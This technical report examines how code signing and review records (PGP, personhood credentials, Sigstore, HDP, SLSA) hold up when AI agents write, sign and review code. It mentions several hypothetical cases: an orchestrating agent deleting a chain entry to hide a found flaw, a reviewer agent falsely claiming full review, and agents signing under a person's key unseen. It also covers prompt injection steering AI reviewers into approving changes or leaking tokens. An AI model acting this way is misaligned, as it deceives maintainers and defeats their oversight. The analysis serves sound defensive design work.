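| Would two colleagues vouch for the signer? | Could have passed | Jia Tan had a real record of work |
| Does the signer have government-issued ID? | Unknown | Nobody knows what documents the attacker could have produced |
| Does the archive match the Git repository? | Fails | The script was only in the archive |

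Even the last check might not have alarmed anyone, since release archives for this kind of project normally include generated files that aren't in Git.

In *The Linux Kernel Trusts Your Code. Should It Trust You?*, Affinidi, a company building a replacement for the kernel's key-signing ritual, presents xz as evidence of the ritual's limits. But xz was not part of the kernel and did not use the ritual, so Jia Tan never had to go through it. Affinidi also writes that a patient attacker "can break the cryptography", although nobody broke any cryptography in the xz attack.

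Jia Tan might well have passed the kernel's test. kernel.org asks signers who use a video call to have worked with the applicant for some time, and Collin had worked with Jia Tan for more than two years. The person behind the account could have talked about their shared patches and discussions. They would also have had to find a second signer and show both signers a face. This would have deterred someone determined to stay hidden, but a state could have sent an employee to the call.

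On 20 March 2024, nine days before Freund's announcement, Collin proposed a kernel change that would have listed Jia Tan in MAINTAINERS for the kernel's own xz code. With that listing, Jia Tan would have needed only the signatures to get a kernel.org account.

### Personhood and relationship credentials

In October 2024, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, cited the xz backdoor and asked for a way for developers to prove, without a central identity database, that they are real people with real relationships. The First Person Project made the resulting proposal, and Affinidi calls the kernel version Linux ID.

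Its makers have two main complaints about the PGP web of trust. It works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, but people may want to keep some relationships private. It also takes too much manual work to extend to thousands of other projects, because Ryabitsev maintains the kernel's keyring largely by hand.

The new system would describe the relationship between Leif and Asha with several kinds of record:

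- **Decentralized identifier:** Leif has an identifier that leads to a document listing his current keys. He can replace a key by updating the document, and the identifier stays the same.
- **Relationship credential:** Asha signs a statement about her relationship with Leif, and Leif signs one about Asha. The statements can expire, and either of them can revoke their own.
- **Membership credential:** The kernel project, acting as a "trust community", signs a statement that Leif is a member.
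- **Personhood credential:** A membership credential also counts as proof of personhood if the community issues no more than one to each real person.

Leif could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show another project that he is a real person without giving his name. In Affinidi's version, he would first prove his identity to a recognised issuer, such as an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation.

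Separating the identifier from the keys would make it easier for maintainers to change keys. In a December 2025 discussion about replacing PGP, started by the developer Foxboron, one participant said that many maintainers haven't changed their signing keys in over ten years because key and identity are so closely tied. With a decentralized identifier, Leif could change keys without asking Asha to vouch for him again. He would still face the usual recovery problem if he lost all his keys.

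Kernel developers and others have raised brief objections online. In a thread started by the kernel developer Leemhuis, a user called krzk asked whether the system was simply the PGP web of trust, a 30-year-old idea. Leemhuis replied that the makers claimed to have solved the web of trust's problems of automation and scale, but Leemhuis hadn't looked closely enough to say whether that was true. In Foxboron's discussion, the participant who had complained about old signing keys also argued that projects could just publish a signed list of which key belongs to which maintainer. Such a list would be enough for a project whose members already know one another, but it would not give Leif the main new ability the makers offer, which is to prove things to a project where nobody knows him.

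The makers tested the system in February 2026 at an event with 200 attendees. Their counts differ: LF Decentralized Trust reported over 650 connections between people, while Affinidi reported 251 connections and 148 relationship credentials. The trial showed that newcomers could use the app, but it did not test whether an impostor could collect credentials. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop for kernel maintainers examined the system later that week.

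Ryabitsev had said in Foxboron's discussion that a replacement was being developed and that the kernel might be able to stop depending on PGP by the middle of 2026. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, the abstract for their talk in Prague on 7 October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) still described the PGP web of trust as the system the kernel used. They promised to demonstrate that their own system was ready for kernel.org to adopt. LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have it ready for review on 8 October by kernel maintainers, who would have to agree to the change. But kernel.org's instructions for accounts and for the keyring describe only PGP signatures.

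### Whether proof of personhood would have stopped xz

Personhood and relationship credentials probably would not have prevented the xz backdoor. A real person was presumably behind the Jia Tan account and could have obtained a personhood credential without revealing a name. If several people shared the account, one of them could have obtained the credential for all of them. Collin could also have issued Jia Tan a relationship credential in good faith, since the two had worked together.

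An issuer that checked documents would have made the attack harder. A reader argued in a comment at LWN, a news site about Linux, that a photo of a passport would prove little, but that checking the passport's data with the government would make it harder to invent someone like Jia Tan. That check would stop many criminals, but not a government willing to issue real documents in a false name.

Proof of personhood would have been more useful against the people who pressured Collin. If Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens were one person, a mailing list that allowed one credential per person would have exposed them, though it would also have had to turn away anyone without a credential. The same rule could also stop an exposed attacker from coming back under another name. Affinidi's chief executive, Glenn Gore, says of the system that "it just raises the cost" of such attacks.

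### An agent with Leif's key

A coding agent on Leif's laptop can sign emailed patches as easily as commits. When it sends a patch with Git's email command, patatt's hook signs the patch with Leif's key. By default, GPG remembers a passphrase for ten minutes after each use, up to a maximum of thirty, so if Leif has signed something recently, he won't see a prompt. b4 then prints the same tick as it would for a patch he had written himself. An unlocked hardware token doesn't prevent this.

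A personhood credential would add only evidence that Leif is a real person, which nobody doubted. It shows that a person obtained the credential, but not that a person was present when a program used it. In the new system, each participant has a "verifiable trust agent", a program that issues and accepts credentials on their behalf. LF Decentralized Trust notes that this program may be an AI agent. Unless the community requires them to meet, Leif's agent and Asha's could exchange relationship credentials without either person being involved.

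The same tools could make the agent's part visible if Leif gave it its own identifier and key, and a signed statement that it acts for him. The February event also covered this idea, under the name "proof of control" for AI agents. A maintainer could then tell the agent's patches from Leif's and would know whom to ask about them, as long as the agent couldn't also use Leif's key. The statement would identify the person responsible for the agent, but it wouldn't show which model wrote the patch or whether Leif had read it.

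## Short-lived credentials in Sigstore and in agent delegation

Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service, lets a developer use a new key for each signature and discard it within minutes, whereas kernel developers work hard to keep a key safe for years. The developer logs in to an existing account instead of storing a key. Automated programs can use the service too, so it is an obvious candidate for signing the work of AI agents.

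### One signature, step by step

Sigstore relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for logging in to one service with an account from another. People can log in with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account. The account provider then issues an identity token, a signed statement of who logged in, which provider issued the token and when the token expires.

If Leif signs a file this way, the steps are as follows, according to Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*:

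1. Leif's software generates a key pair in memory.
2. Leif logs in through a browser, and the provider returns an identity token containing his email address.
3. The software signs the token's subject field with the new private key. It sends this signature, the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
4. Fulcio downloads the provider's public keys and checks the token. It also checks the software's signature, which shows that the sender holds the private key.
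5. Fulcio issues a certificate containing the public key, Leif's email address and the provider's web address. It also enters the certificate in a public log. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
6. The software signs the file with the private key.
7. The software uploads the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's log of signatures, which adds a timestamp.
8. The software destroys the private key.

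Both logs are transparency logs, which means their operators can add entries but can't secretly remove any. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers those below it, so the top hash depends on every entry. Rekor regularly signs the top hash and the time. If the operator changed an old entry, the top hash would no longer match the copies other people had saved.

A verifier can check the signature years after the certificate expired. The signature must match the public key in the certificate, and the certificate must come from Fulcio and appear in the certificate log. The Rekor entry must be dated within the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. This entry provides independent evidence of the signing time, which a date in the signed record itself can't provide. The verifier also checks that the email address and identity provider in the certificate are the ones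 they expected.

### A commit signed with gitsign

Sigstore's gitsign tool applies this procedure to Git commits. Leif installs it, sets it as Git's signing program and commits as usual. A browser window opens for him to log in, and gitsign completes the remaining steps. Sigstore's *Gitsign* shows an example in which `git verify-commit` reports a "Good signature from [billy@chainguard.dev]" and confirms that the signature and the Rekor entry are valid.

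That message is easy to misread, because a stranger who signs with their own Google account gets a good signature too. Sigstore's *gitsign verify* therefore recommends a different command, which also checks the identity in the certificate. To check a commit from Leif, Nadia would run:

`gitsign verify --certificate-identity=leif@example.com --certificate-oidc-issuer=https://accounts.google.com HEAD`

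She specifies the provider as well as the address because another provider might vouch for the same address after weaker checks. If either value is wrong, the command fails. Nadia still has to know that leif@example.com is Leif's address, so a project needs a trusted list of its members' identities, much as it would need a list of their keys.

Buildkite's *Signed Git commits with Sigstore, Gitsign and OIDC* shows a commit's signing certificate, which was valid from 12:17:56 to 12:27:56 on 27 May 2023. Anyone checking the commit now needs its Rekor entry to confirm that it was signed during those ten minutes. According to Sigstore's *Gitsign FAQ*, GitHub doesn't consult Rekor or trust Fulcio's root certificate, so it labels these commits "Unverified", the same label it gives commits with invalid signatures.

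### Where trust moves

Leif now has no signing key to back up, rotate or lose. If his laptop breaks, he logs in from another one and carries on. Sigstore doesn't need to revoke certificates either, because they expire so quickly.

In exchange, Nadia has to trust several organisations that had no part in a signature made with Leif's own key. Sigstore's *Security model* sets out what happens if each of them fails:

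| Who fails | What can happen | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The login provider, or Leif's account there | An attacker gets a certificate in Leif's name | The certificate appears in the public log |
| Fulcio | It issues a certificate without a proper login | The certificate appears in the public log |
| Rekor | Its operator enters a false time, which is easiest over short periods | Signed timestamps that others have saved |
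| The people who should monitor the logs | Misuse by any of the others goes unnoticed | Nothing in Sigstore itself |

Verifiers must reject certificates that aren't in the log, so an attacker can't use a false certificate in secret. But Fulcio doesn't check the log for suspicious entries, so Leif has to watch for certificates he didn't request. If he doesn't, the log only helps investigators afterwards.

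Five people from different companies and academic institutions hold another set of keys, which protects Fulcio's and Rekor's own keys. Verifiers use this set to obtain the right keys for the two services.

Account theft is probably the most practical attack. Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about JavaScript, discusses an attack on the Axios library in which the attacker took over a maintainer's logged-in session. The blog argues that if Axios had used Sigstore-based publishing, the signature on the malicious release would still have identified the maintainer. Jia Tan, the xz attacker, could have logged in normally for every release without stealing an account.

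An agent on Leif's laptop poses a similar problem. gitsign normally opens a browser, which gives Leif a chance to notice an unexpected signature. But it can cache the credential, much as GPG caches a passphrase, and the agent can then sign without a prompt. Leif would see the entry in the log under his address, with nothing to show that the agent made it.

### What a job's certificate contains

A program can sign without anybody logging in if the platform that runs it issues an identity token. An identity issued to a running program instead of a person is called a workload identity. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, provides such tokens, and gitsign detects them automatically, according to the software security company Chainguard.

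The certificate for such a job names a workflow, the file that defines what the job does. An AI reviewer's certificate might name `https://github.com/acme/shop/.github/workflows/review.yml@refs/heads/main`. Sigstore considered using only the repository but found this too broad, since any workflow there would match, possibly including one started by a stranger's pull request. A job number would be too narrow, because it changes with every run.

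Fulcio can add other details from the platform's token. Sigstore's list of certificate fields answers some of the questions that Nadia might ask about the reviewer, but leaves out those specific to AI:

| Question about the reviewer | Is the answer in the certificate? |
|---|---|
| Which repository and commit did the job use? | Yes |
| Which version of the workflow file did it follow? | Yes |
| What kind of event started it? | Yes |
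| Did it run on the platform's machines or the customer's? | Yes |
| Which particular run was it? | Yes, as a web address |
| Which model did it use? | No |
| What instructions did the model receive? | No |
| Who steered it, or wrote the text it read? | No |

Nadia may be able to recover some of the missing facts. If the project stores the model's name and the system prompt in the repository, she can use the commit hash in the certificate to find the exact version of both. She would still have to trust the provider to run the model it advertises under that name. The workflow might also download further instructions, and the text of the pull request can influence the model.

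Some platforms supply much less. Buildkite, another service for automated jobs, doesn't provide the repository's address or the version of the job's instructions in a form that Fulcio copies. Its example certificate identifies Buildkite and the pipeline (Buildkite's name for a sequence of jobs), but contains no commit hash.

Even a detailed certificate identifies the whole job rather than the step that signed. If the workflow downloads code, runs tests, asks a model for a review and then signs the result, any step with access to the token could have signed. The signature therefore shows that the job produced the approval, but a short script in the same workflow could have written "approve" without calling the model.

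Organisations can also issue workload identities within their own systems. SPIFFE is a standard for naming programs and giving them short-lived certificates or tokens, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Before issuing a credential, SPIRE checks properties of the running process, such as the container it belongs to. Fulcio can also accept SPIFFE identities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identities don't show which model is running either. Showing that requires an additional check, such as remote attestation.

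### Keys within an agent's reach

An AI reviewer has to read text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack called prompt injection. If the agent can read a signing key or an identity token, an attacker may get it to sign a false statement or send them the credential, without needing access to the owner's account. An agent that works through a person's login exposes that person's account in the same way.

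Short lifetimes offer less protection than one might expect. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, on the package site npm. The attack later spread to more than 170 packages. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers obtained valid Sigstore signatures on the TanStack files:

1. They opened a pull request from a fork. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from such requests with the project's own permissions.
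2. Their code altered a store of downloaded packages that several workflows shared.
3. The release workflow later loaded the altered packages, so the attackers' code ran inside it. The code read the identity token from the job's memory, used it to authenticate to Fulcio and published the malicious files.

The resulting records listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a verifier comparing them with the expected values would have found nothing wrong. The private keys and certificates soon became useless, but the signatures stayed valid. Both workflow runs that published malicious files ended in failure, and an alert for any run that publishes files but ends in failure could have exposed the attack within minutes.

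The attackers had to get their own code into the release job. If an agent were running in that job, they might need only text that got the agent to run a command that reads the token.

SLSA recommends that the job have no access to the signing identity. A separate service observes the job and signs a record of it with a key that the job can't use. On GitHub, a project can come close to this by calling a shared workflow that does the signing, but it then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

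How much a separate service helps an AI reviewer depends on what the service agrees to sign. Suppose a pull request contains hidden text that takes control of the agent:

| Who signs | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| The agent, with a key it can read | Copy the key and sign any statement elsewhere until the key stops being accepted |
| A service that signs whatever the agent sends | Obtain a signature on any statement while the agent is under their influence |
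| A service that fills in the commit, session and reviewer's name itself | Change the verdict and comments for that commit |

The middle design has the same weakness as an unlocked hardware token. The service in the last row is stronger because it checks or supplies part of the statement. It could also record which model the agent called, if the agent's requests to the model pass through it. If someone manipulated the agent, the service would still sign the resulting verdict, and the signature would correctly show that the agent produced it.

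### Agent cards and decentralized identifiers

An operator could publish a signed description of the agent that includes the details a workload certificate omits. Agents already describe themselves to one another in files called agent cards, which include their claimed skills. An attacker who replaces a card can redirect an agent's traffic or add harmful tool descriptions, even if the program serving the card has a valid SPIFFE identity.

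Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes an experimental system for verifying where an agent's card came from and what is serving it. When a project builds the agent, a GitHub workflow signs the card through Sigstore and records the repository and commit it came from. When the agent runs, the system uses SPIFFE to confirm that the card belongs to the program serving it. Teams can start in an audit mode, which reports failures but blocks nothing.

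Once a team enforces the Sigstore check, the system rejects cards with invalid signatures but still accepts unsigned cards so that older agents keep working. So an attacker who can replace a card could apparently evade this check by leaving the new card unsigned. Red Hat also acknowledges that neither check proves an agent has the skills it claims. If a card listed a model and a system prompt, the checks would not prove that the agent used them either.

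Ramil and colleagues build on decentralized identifiers, which the First Person Project proposed for kernel developers. An operator creates one from a public key, without asking a central registrar. They argue that this suits agents because operators copy and delete them quickly, across organisations that may not trust one another. But one person can also create thousands of identifiers at almost no cost, so the framework attaches three more kinds of evidence to each agent: a hash of its model, a record of its behaviour, and a time-limited authorisation from a responsible person.

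The paper claims that the hash ties an agent's identity to its code without relying on a third party. But an operator can publish the hash of one model and run another, and the framework does not include the special hardware that could report which model is loaded. Anyone trying to detect a substitution would therefore have to rely on the behavioural record, and distinguish a changed model from ordinary variation in the old one's answers.

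### Recording who asked for a review

Agents increasingly pass tasks to other agents, and the name of the person who made the original request can get lost. Otsuka and colleagues report that OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, handles a single handover well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying longer chains of handovers.

In April, Dalugoda (2026) proposed the Human Delegation Provenance protocol in *HDP*. The protocol defines a token that travels with a task. The token contains a description of the person's request and a signed entry, called a hop, for each agent that handles the task. Dalugoda (2026) revised the design on 6 October in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*.

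Suppose Asha wants a security review of a pull request. She asks an orchestrating agent, which divides work among other agents, and it passes the task to a reviewing agent. A server at Asha's company is the issuer, which signs the token.

| Entry | Text | Who supplied the text | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Review all of pull request 412 for security flaws." | Asha | Issuer |
| Hop 1 | "Ask the reviewer to check the login code." | Orchestrating agent | Issuer |
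| Hop 2 | "Checked the login code. Found no flaws." | Reviewing agent | Issuer |

The token also contains a version number, a header with its ID, times and session, an identifier for Asha, and a scope. The scope holds the request and any limits she stated, such as which tools the agents may use. Write Sign(…) for the operation in which the issuer puts data into a standard format and signs it with its private key. Then the three signatures are:

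- s₀ = Sign(version, header, Asha's identifier, scope, empty chain)
- s₁ = Sign(s₀, hop 1)
- s₂ = Sign(s₀, hop 1 with s₁, hop 2)

Each signature covers everything before it. If somebody rewords hop 1, s₁ no longer matches, and neither does s₂.

Nadia, who is auditing the review, needs only the token and the issuer's public key:

1. She checks that her software supports the token's version.
2. She temporarily empties the chain and checks s₀.
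3. She checks that the hops are numbered 1 and 2, that each refers back to an earlier entry, and that their timestamps never go backwards.
4. She rebuilds the data behind s₁ and s₂ and checks both signatures.
5. If the scope sets a maximum number of hops, she checks that the chain doesn't exceed it.

Every check passes. Nadia then compares the texts and notices that Asha asked for a review of the whole pull request, but the orchestrating agent passed on only the login code. "Found no flaws" therefore covers only part of the change. The October draft presents this kind of comparison as HDP's distinguishing contribution.

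In the April version, agents also checked the token before acting and rejected it if it had expired or came from another session. The October draft removes those checks. An HDP token now only records an authorisation, and services must not grant or refuse any action because of it. A reviewer, Alan Karp, had pointed out that the checks would amount to a second access control system alongside the main one. This would give attackers another target, and the main system might not cope with the extra refusals.

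### What the chain leaves open

The token doesn't prove that Asha made the request. The issuer signs on her behalf, so a faulty or compromised issuer could create a valid token for a request she never made. The agents didn't sign anything either, so hop 2 shows only that the issuer recorded a claim about the reviewing agent, possibly without informing it. Dalugoda plans to add optional signing with the agents' own keys in a later version.

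The chain may also be incomplete. Suppose the reviewing agent did find a flaw and the orchestrating agent wants to hide it. The orchestrating agent can delete hop 2 and tell Asha the code is safe. The remaining signatures, s₀ and s₁, are still valid because neither covers hop 2. Checking that the last agent in the chain sent the token doesn't help, because after the deletion the orchestrating agent is both. The April paper stated that verification would detect the removal of any hop, and the October draft corrects that claim for hops at the end of the chain.

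Someone outside the chain can guard against this by keeping a receipt that includes a hash of the complete token and the time they saw it. But a receipt can't show work that nobody recorded, such as when an agent passes on a task without adding a hop.

The text of a hop is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. A reviewing agent that skipped most of the login code can still report checking all of it. The October draft therefore recommends that a component outside the agent's control write the entry, such as the gateway through which the agent uses its tools. A gateway can record which files the agent opened, but not how carefully the model considered them. The draft also says that HDP doesn't detect or prevent prompt injection. HDP has an optional field for a fingerprint of the model, but the verification steps don't test whether that model ran.

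*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates four claims that people often confuse: who an agent is, what authority somebody gave it, whether a particular request is allowed, and what the agent then did. HDP mainly provides evidence about the authority somebody gave the agent. In the example, it supports the statement that Asha asked for a review. It doesn't establish how the reviewing agent reached its verdict, or whether Asha read the verdict and agreed with it.

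### Deployed systems and proposals

Sigstore and SPIFFE are in everyday use, but the systems designed specifically for AI agents are mostly at an early stage.

| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Fulcio and Rekor | Deployed as public services; npm uses Sigstore for records of where packages came from |
| gitsign | Released, with packages for Debian and Ubuntu; GitHub doesn't recognise its signatures as verified |
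| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Deployed; Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as production-ready |
| Red Hat's signed agent cards | Open-source code under development, not part of a supported product |
| Ramil and colleagues' framework for agent identifiers | Research proposal |
| HDP | An individual's draft specification, with published software |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's authorisation proofs | Proof of concept that implements part of their model |

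Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, and the IETF has not adopted HDP. When the October draft appeared, HDP's reference software still performed the pre-action checks that the draft had removed.

Even simpler forms of signing are rare among agents. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed 30 deployed agent systems and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signed its requests.

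## Signed review records in SLSA and gittuf

A signed commit shows which key someone used to sign a change, but not who reviewed it. Sigstore can tie a signature to a login or an automated job, but the signer still decides what to put in the signed file. Project maintainers who want others to be able to check their reviews therefore have to decide what a review record contains, who must sign it and which rule it counts towards. SLSA is a framework whose attestation model separates a claim from the signature on it. Its version 1.2, released on 24 November 2025, includes a standard for managing source code. The open-source tool gittuf stores the rules and approvals in the repository itself.

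### What goes into a review record

Suppose Asha approves Leif's change. If the record contains only "Asha approved pull request 412", Leif can add ten lines afterwards and the record will still appear to cover them. A useful record identifies the exact revision, the reviewer, the verdict, the time and the rule.

The in-toto project publishes a common format for signed statements about how people make software. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the standard that covers source code, lists a "code review" attestation among its examples of evidence but leaves the format to each platform. The example below uses in-toto's outer structure, with invented predicate contents and shortened hashes.

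```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [{
    "uri": "https://example.com/acme/shop/commit/7c1e...",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "7c1e...", "gitTree": "e09b..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "https://example.com/code-review/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "reviewer": "human:asha",
    "verdict": "approved",
    "reviewedAt": "2026-12-01T14:05:00Z",
    "target": "refs/heads/main",
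    "previousRevision": "41ad...",
    "policy": "https://example.com/acme/review-rules/v3"
  }
}
```

| Field | What it records | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | The version of the in-toto format | Software might misread the other fields |
| `subject` | The revision, as a web address for people and as hashes for software | Someone could attach the approval to different code |
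| `predicateType` | The kind of claim that follows | A verifier could mistake a test result for a review |
| `reviewer` | Who gave the verdict | Nobody could tell whether the author had approved their own change |
| `verdict` | What the reviewer decided | A comment could pass for an approval |
| `reviewedAt` | When the reviewer decided | Nobody could tell whether the approval came before the merge |
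| `target`, `previousRevision` | The branch that will change, and its state beforehand | An approval for a test branch could let the code into a release |
| `policy` | The rules in force at the time | Auditors might apply rules that the project adopted later |

The subject has two hashes because a commit's ID covers its signature, and Ginesin showed that an outsider can give the same signed commit a second valid ID. The tree hash covers only the files, so it stays the same.

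If Asha's own computer supplies the time of her review, that time is only her claim. A January 2025 draft of SLSA addressed this by requiring the platform to record review times and prohibiting timestamps supplied by users.

Asha also can't attest that the change satisfied a two-person rule, since that depends on what somebody else did. She can only name the rule. Whoever has all the records must decide whether the change met it and sign that conclusion separately.

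### Pinning a reviewer's name to a key

Requiring a signature from any trusted key doesn't stop insiders from signing as one another, as the false reviews in Leif's name showed. The attest tool from CorvidLabs prevents this by pinning each reviewer's name to a key. An AI reviewer needs a pin too. Suppose one runs on the project's build server, which has a trusted key of its own:

```json
"signerPinning": {
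  "human:asha": "ASHA_KEY",
  "human:leif": "LEIF_KEY",
  "agent:reviewer": "BUILD_SERVER_KEY"
}
```

The first line stops an attacker who takes control of the AI reviewer from signing as Asha with the build server's key. Without the last line, Leif could write a favourable review of his own change, label it "agent:reviewer" and sign it with his own trusted key. Pinning doesn't help if Asha keeps a copy of her key on the build server, where the agent can read it.

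### The four levels of the source track

SLSA has separate "tracks" for building software and for managing its source code. The source track has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it:

| Level | What it requires | What it gives someone who uses the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system | An exact revision to refer to |
| 2 | The platform preserves each branch's history and issues signed evidence for every new revision | A record of who changed what, and when |
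| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules on chosen branches and tags | Evidence that the rules applied to each change |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | Some protection against a single malicious insider |

A project claims a SLSA level only from a particular revision onwards. If an administrator switches a rule off, merges something and switches it back on, the project can claim the level again only from a later revision. This counters a common way of bypassing rules, as long as the platform reports the gap accurately.

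The detailed evidence, called source provenance, records how a revision came to exist: where it was hosted, when the platform generated it, what process the project followed, who contributed and which revisions came before. The platform has to create this evidence when the branch changes, because evidence reconstructed later would be less credible. Each platform chooses its own format because platforms work differently.

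Most users won't want to learn every platform's format, so the platform also issues a verification summary. This is an in-toto statement containing the revision's hash, the repository, the branches that pointed to the revision, the policy, the result and the level. None of the summary's standard fields identifies a reviewer, so anyone who wants to know who approved a change has to find the provenance, which the platform may give only to people who can already read the code.

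Before Nadia checks a summary, SLSA recommends that she list the platforms she trusts, the key each one uses and the highest level she will believe from it. She might accept level 3 from one platform but only level 2 from another that claims level 3. She then checks that the summary comes from a platform on her list and matches the revision she downloaded. She also checks that the repository and branch are the ones she expected, because an attacker could otherwise give her a genuine summary for an experimental branch.

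The standard's list of values that a platform may enter as the level ends at level 3. Read literally, the standard doesn't let a platform report that a project has reached level 4. The January 2025 draft had the same list but only three levels, so the editors probably forgot to extend the list when they added level 4.

### Why two-party review was disputed

SLSA first left two-party review out of the source track because its members couldn't agree on it. In a blog post about a later drafting meeting, SLSA called the subject controversial and gave the arguments on both sides. Two-party review is the strongest control against many ways an attacker could modify source code, and large companies often adopt it early. But a project with one maintainer may have nobody to do the second review.

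The compromise was to make it the top level, so that a lone maintainer can still reach level 3. The drafters also suggested that reviewers concentrate on security, so that they wouldn't feel obliged to argue about variable names. Smith (2025), in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, writes from the point of view of a large software company, SAS Institute, where level 4 became the "gold standard for production code".

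Each change needs two different trusted people, either the uploader and one reviewer or two reviewers. Approval applies to the final version in one context, such as one branch, and later edits need another review. The platform must also clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do.

Under the rule, Lasse Collin would have had to approve Jia Tan's changes to XZ Utils, including the files that hid the backdoor. But those files looked like compressed test data, and SLSA recommends but doesn't require that platforms help people interpret files that aren't plain text. The script that unpacked the backdoor was only in the release archives, which the rule doesn't cover because it applies to the repository's branches.

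The rule also has a gap when agents write the code. If Leif uploads an agent's work from his own account, he counts as one of the two trusted persons even if he has read none of it, and only Asha's approval is still needed. If the agent uploads the same change from its own account, two people have to review it. A project can therefore halve the required human review by letting agents use their owners' accounts. Reviewers' accounts have the same weakness. At the company Bashi, AI approvals met such a rule without showing that a human had made a decision.

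### Trusted persons and trusted robots

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An untrusted person may comment on a change but not approve it. Automation has a role of its own, the trusted robot, whose definition changed during 2025:

- **January 2025 draft:** "Automation with an authentic identity", which the organisation authorises "to propose and/or approve changes to the source".
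- **Version 1.2:** Automation that the organisation authorises "to act in explicitly defined contexts". No one may be able to influence its identity or codebase unilaterally.

Under the draft, an AI reviewer with its own account could clearly have approved changes. The new wording in SLSA's *Source* first appeared in the first release candidate for version 1.2, which also introduced level 4. SLSA didn't explain the change in the drafts, although it had listed "Refine requirements/guidance for trusted robots" as an unfinished task in an earlier one.

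The most likely reason is an attack that SLSA described in a draft of its threat list. An insider takes over a robot account that can contribute code, uses it to propose a change, and approves the change from their own account. The platform records two accounts, but one person controls both. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* describes the same attack with a second human account, and tells projects to map every account to a specific person. If robots could approve changes, anyone able to edit a robot's code could supply the second approval. The new definition excludes robots that one person can control in this way, and the two-party rule counts only humans.

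The draft threat list required two-person review for all changes, "even changes authored by robots", but the final standard, version 1.2, lets an organisation give a trusted robot a permanent exception to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. The standard's examples are Dependabot, which updates dependencies, and programs that copy code between repositories.

### Could an AI reviewer be a trusted robot?

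Suppose a company runs an AI reviewer that uses a vendor's model through the internet, and the vendor updates the model from time to time. Several things affect its verdicts, and different people control them:

| What affects the verdict | Who might change it alone | Does it meet SLSA's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's account and key | An administrator | Yes, if any change needs two people |
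| The program that calls the model | A developer | Yes, if the code is on a branch with two-party review |
| The system prompt | Whoever can edit the settings | Yes, if the prompt is stored and reviewed with the code |
| The model | The vendor | Unclear |
| The text of the pull request | The author of the change | The definition doesn't cover it |

The company can deal with the first three rows itself. The answer for the model depends on whether "codebase" includes a model's weights, and SLSA doesn't define the word. The AI reviewer qualifies if "codebase" means only the program's source code, but not if it means everything that determines what the robot does, because the vendor can change the reviewer without asking the company.

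Vendor updates alone can't be disqualifying, because SLSA's own example is Dependabot, which GitHub can update without its customers' approval. "Unilaterally" could mean that no single person at the vendor may make the change. For ordinary software, a vendor could meet that condition by having two engineers read every edit. The condition is much harder to meet for a model, because two engineers can approve the release of new weights but can't tell from comparing them with the old ones which flaws the reviewer will now miss.

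The company would have the best case if it used a fixed version of the model, recorded that version beside the prompt and required two people to change either one. It would still rely on the vendor to run the named version. If the vendor updates the model at will, an AI reviewer meets the wording of the definition only if "codebase" excludes the model. The definition then no longer protects against much of what could change the reviewer's verdict.

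The last row is a more serious problem because the author of a change can try to manipulate the reviewer without altering its identity or code. *GitHub has to change* (2026), a developer's blog post, asks for a way to remove reviewing rights from bots, so that an employee can't get around review "by tricking the bot to approve". It also asks GitHub to let projects write separate rules for humans and agents. The SLSA specification distinguishes between the two, but a platform can enforce that distinction only if agents use their own accounts.

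The AI reviewer's approval would not count towards level 4, which needs two humans, even if the reviewer qualified as a trusted robot. The organisation can still require an AI review as one of its own rules at level 3. It can report that review in the summary under a name whose meaning it alone decides, such as `ORG_SOURCE_AI_REVIEWED`.

The exception for robots is riskier because its wording doesn't limit it to simple tools like Dependabot. A company could call its coding agent a trusted robot and let it merge its own work, and the standard fields of the verification summary would not show the exception.

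### Rules that the hosting platform can't change

All of SLSA's evidence can come from the hosting platform, which also enforces the rules. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains why this is a weakness. Rules such as required reviews are settings in the platform's database, not part of Git, so someone who copies the repository doesn't receive them.

Git also doesn't sign the pointers it uses for branches and tags. A hostile platform can point `main` at an older commit from before a security fix, and every signature on that commit will still be valid. In March 2025, an attacker used a stolen access token to point almost every tag of tj-actions/changed-files at one malicious commit. About 23,000 repositories used this add-on for GitHub's automated jobs.

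*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes an earlier scheme used by GNU Guix, a system for installing software. A file in the repository lists the fingerprints of the keys allowed to sign commits, and anyone can check the commit history against it offline, even years later. The scheme doesn't record approvals or branch movements, and anyone who steals one of the keys can add a commit.

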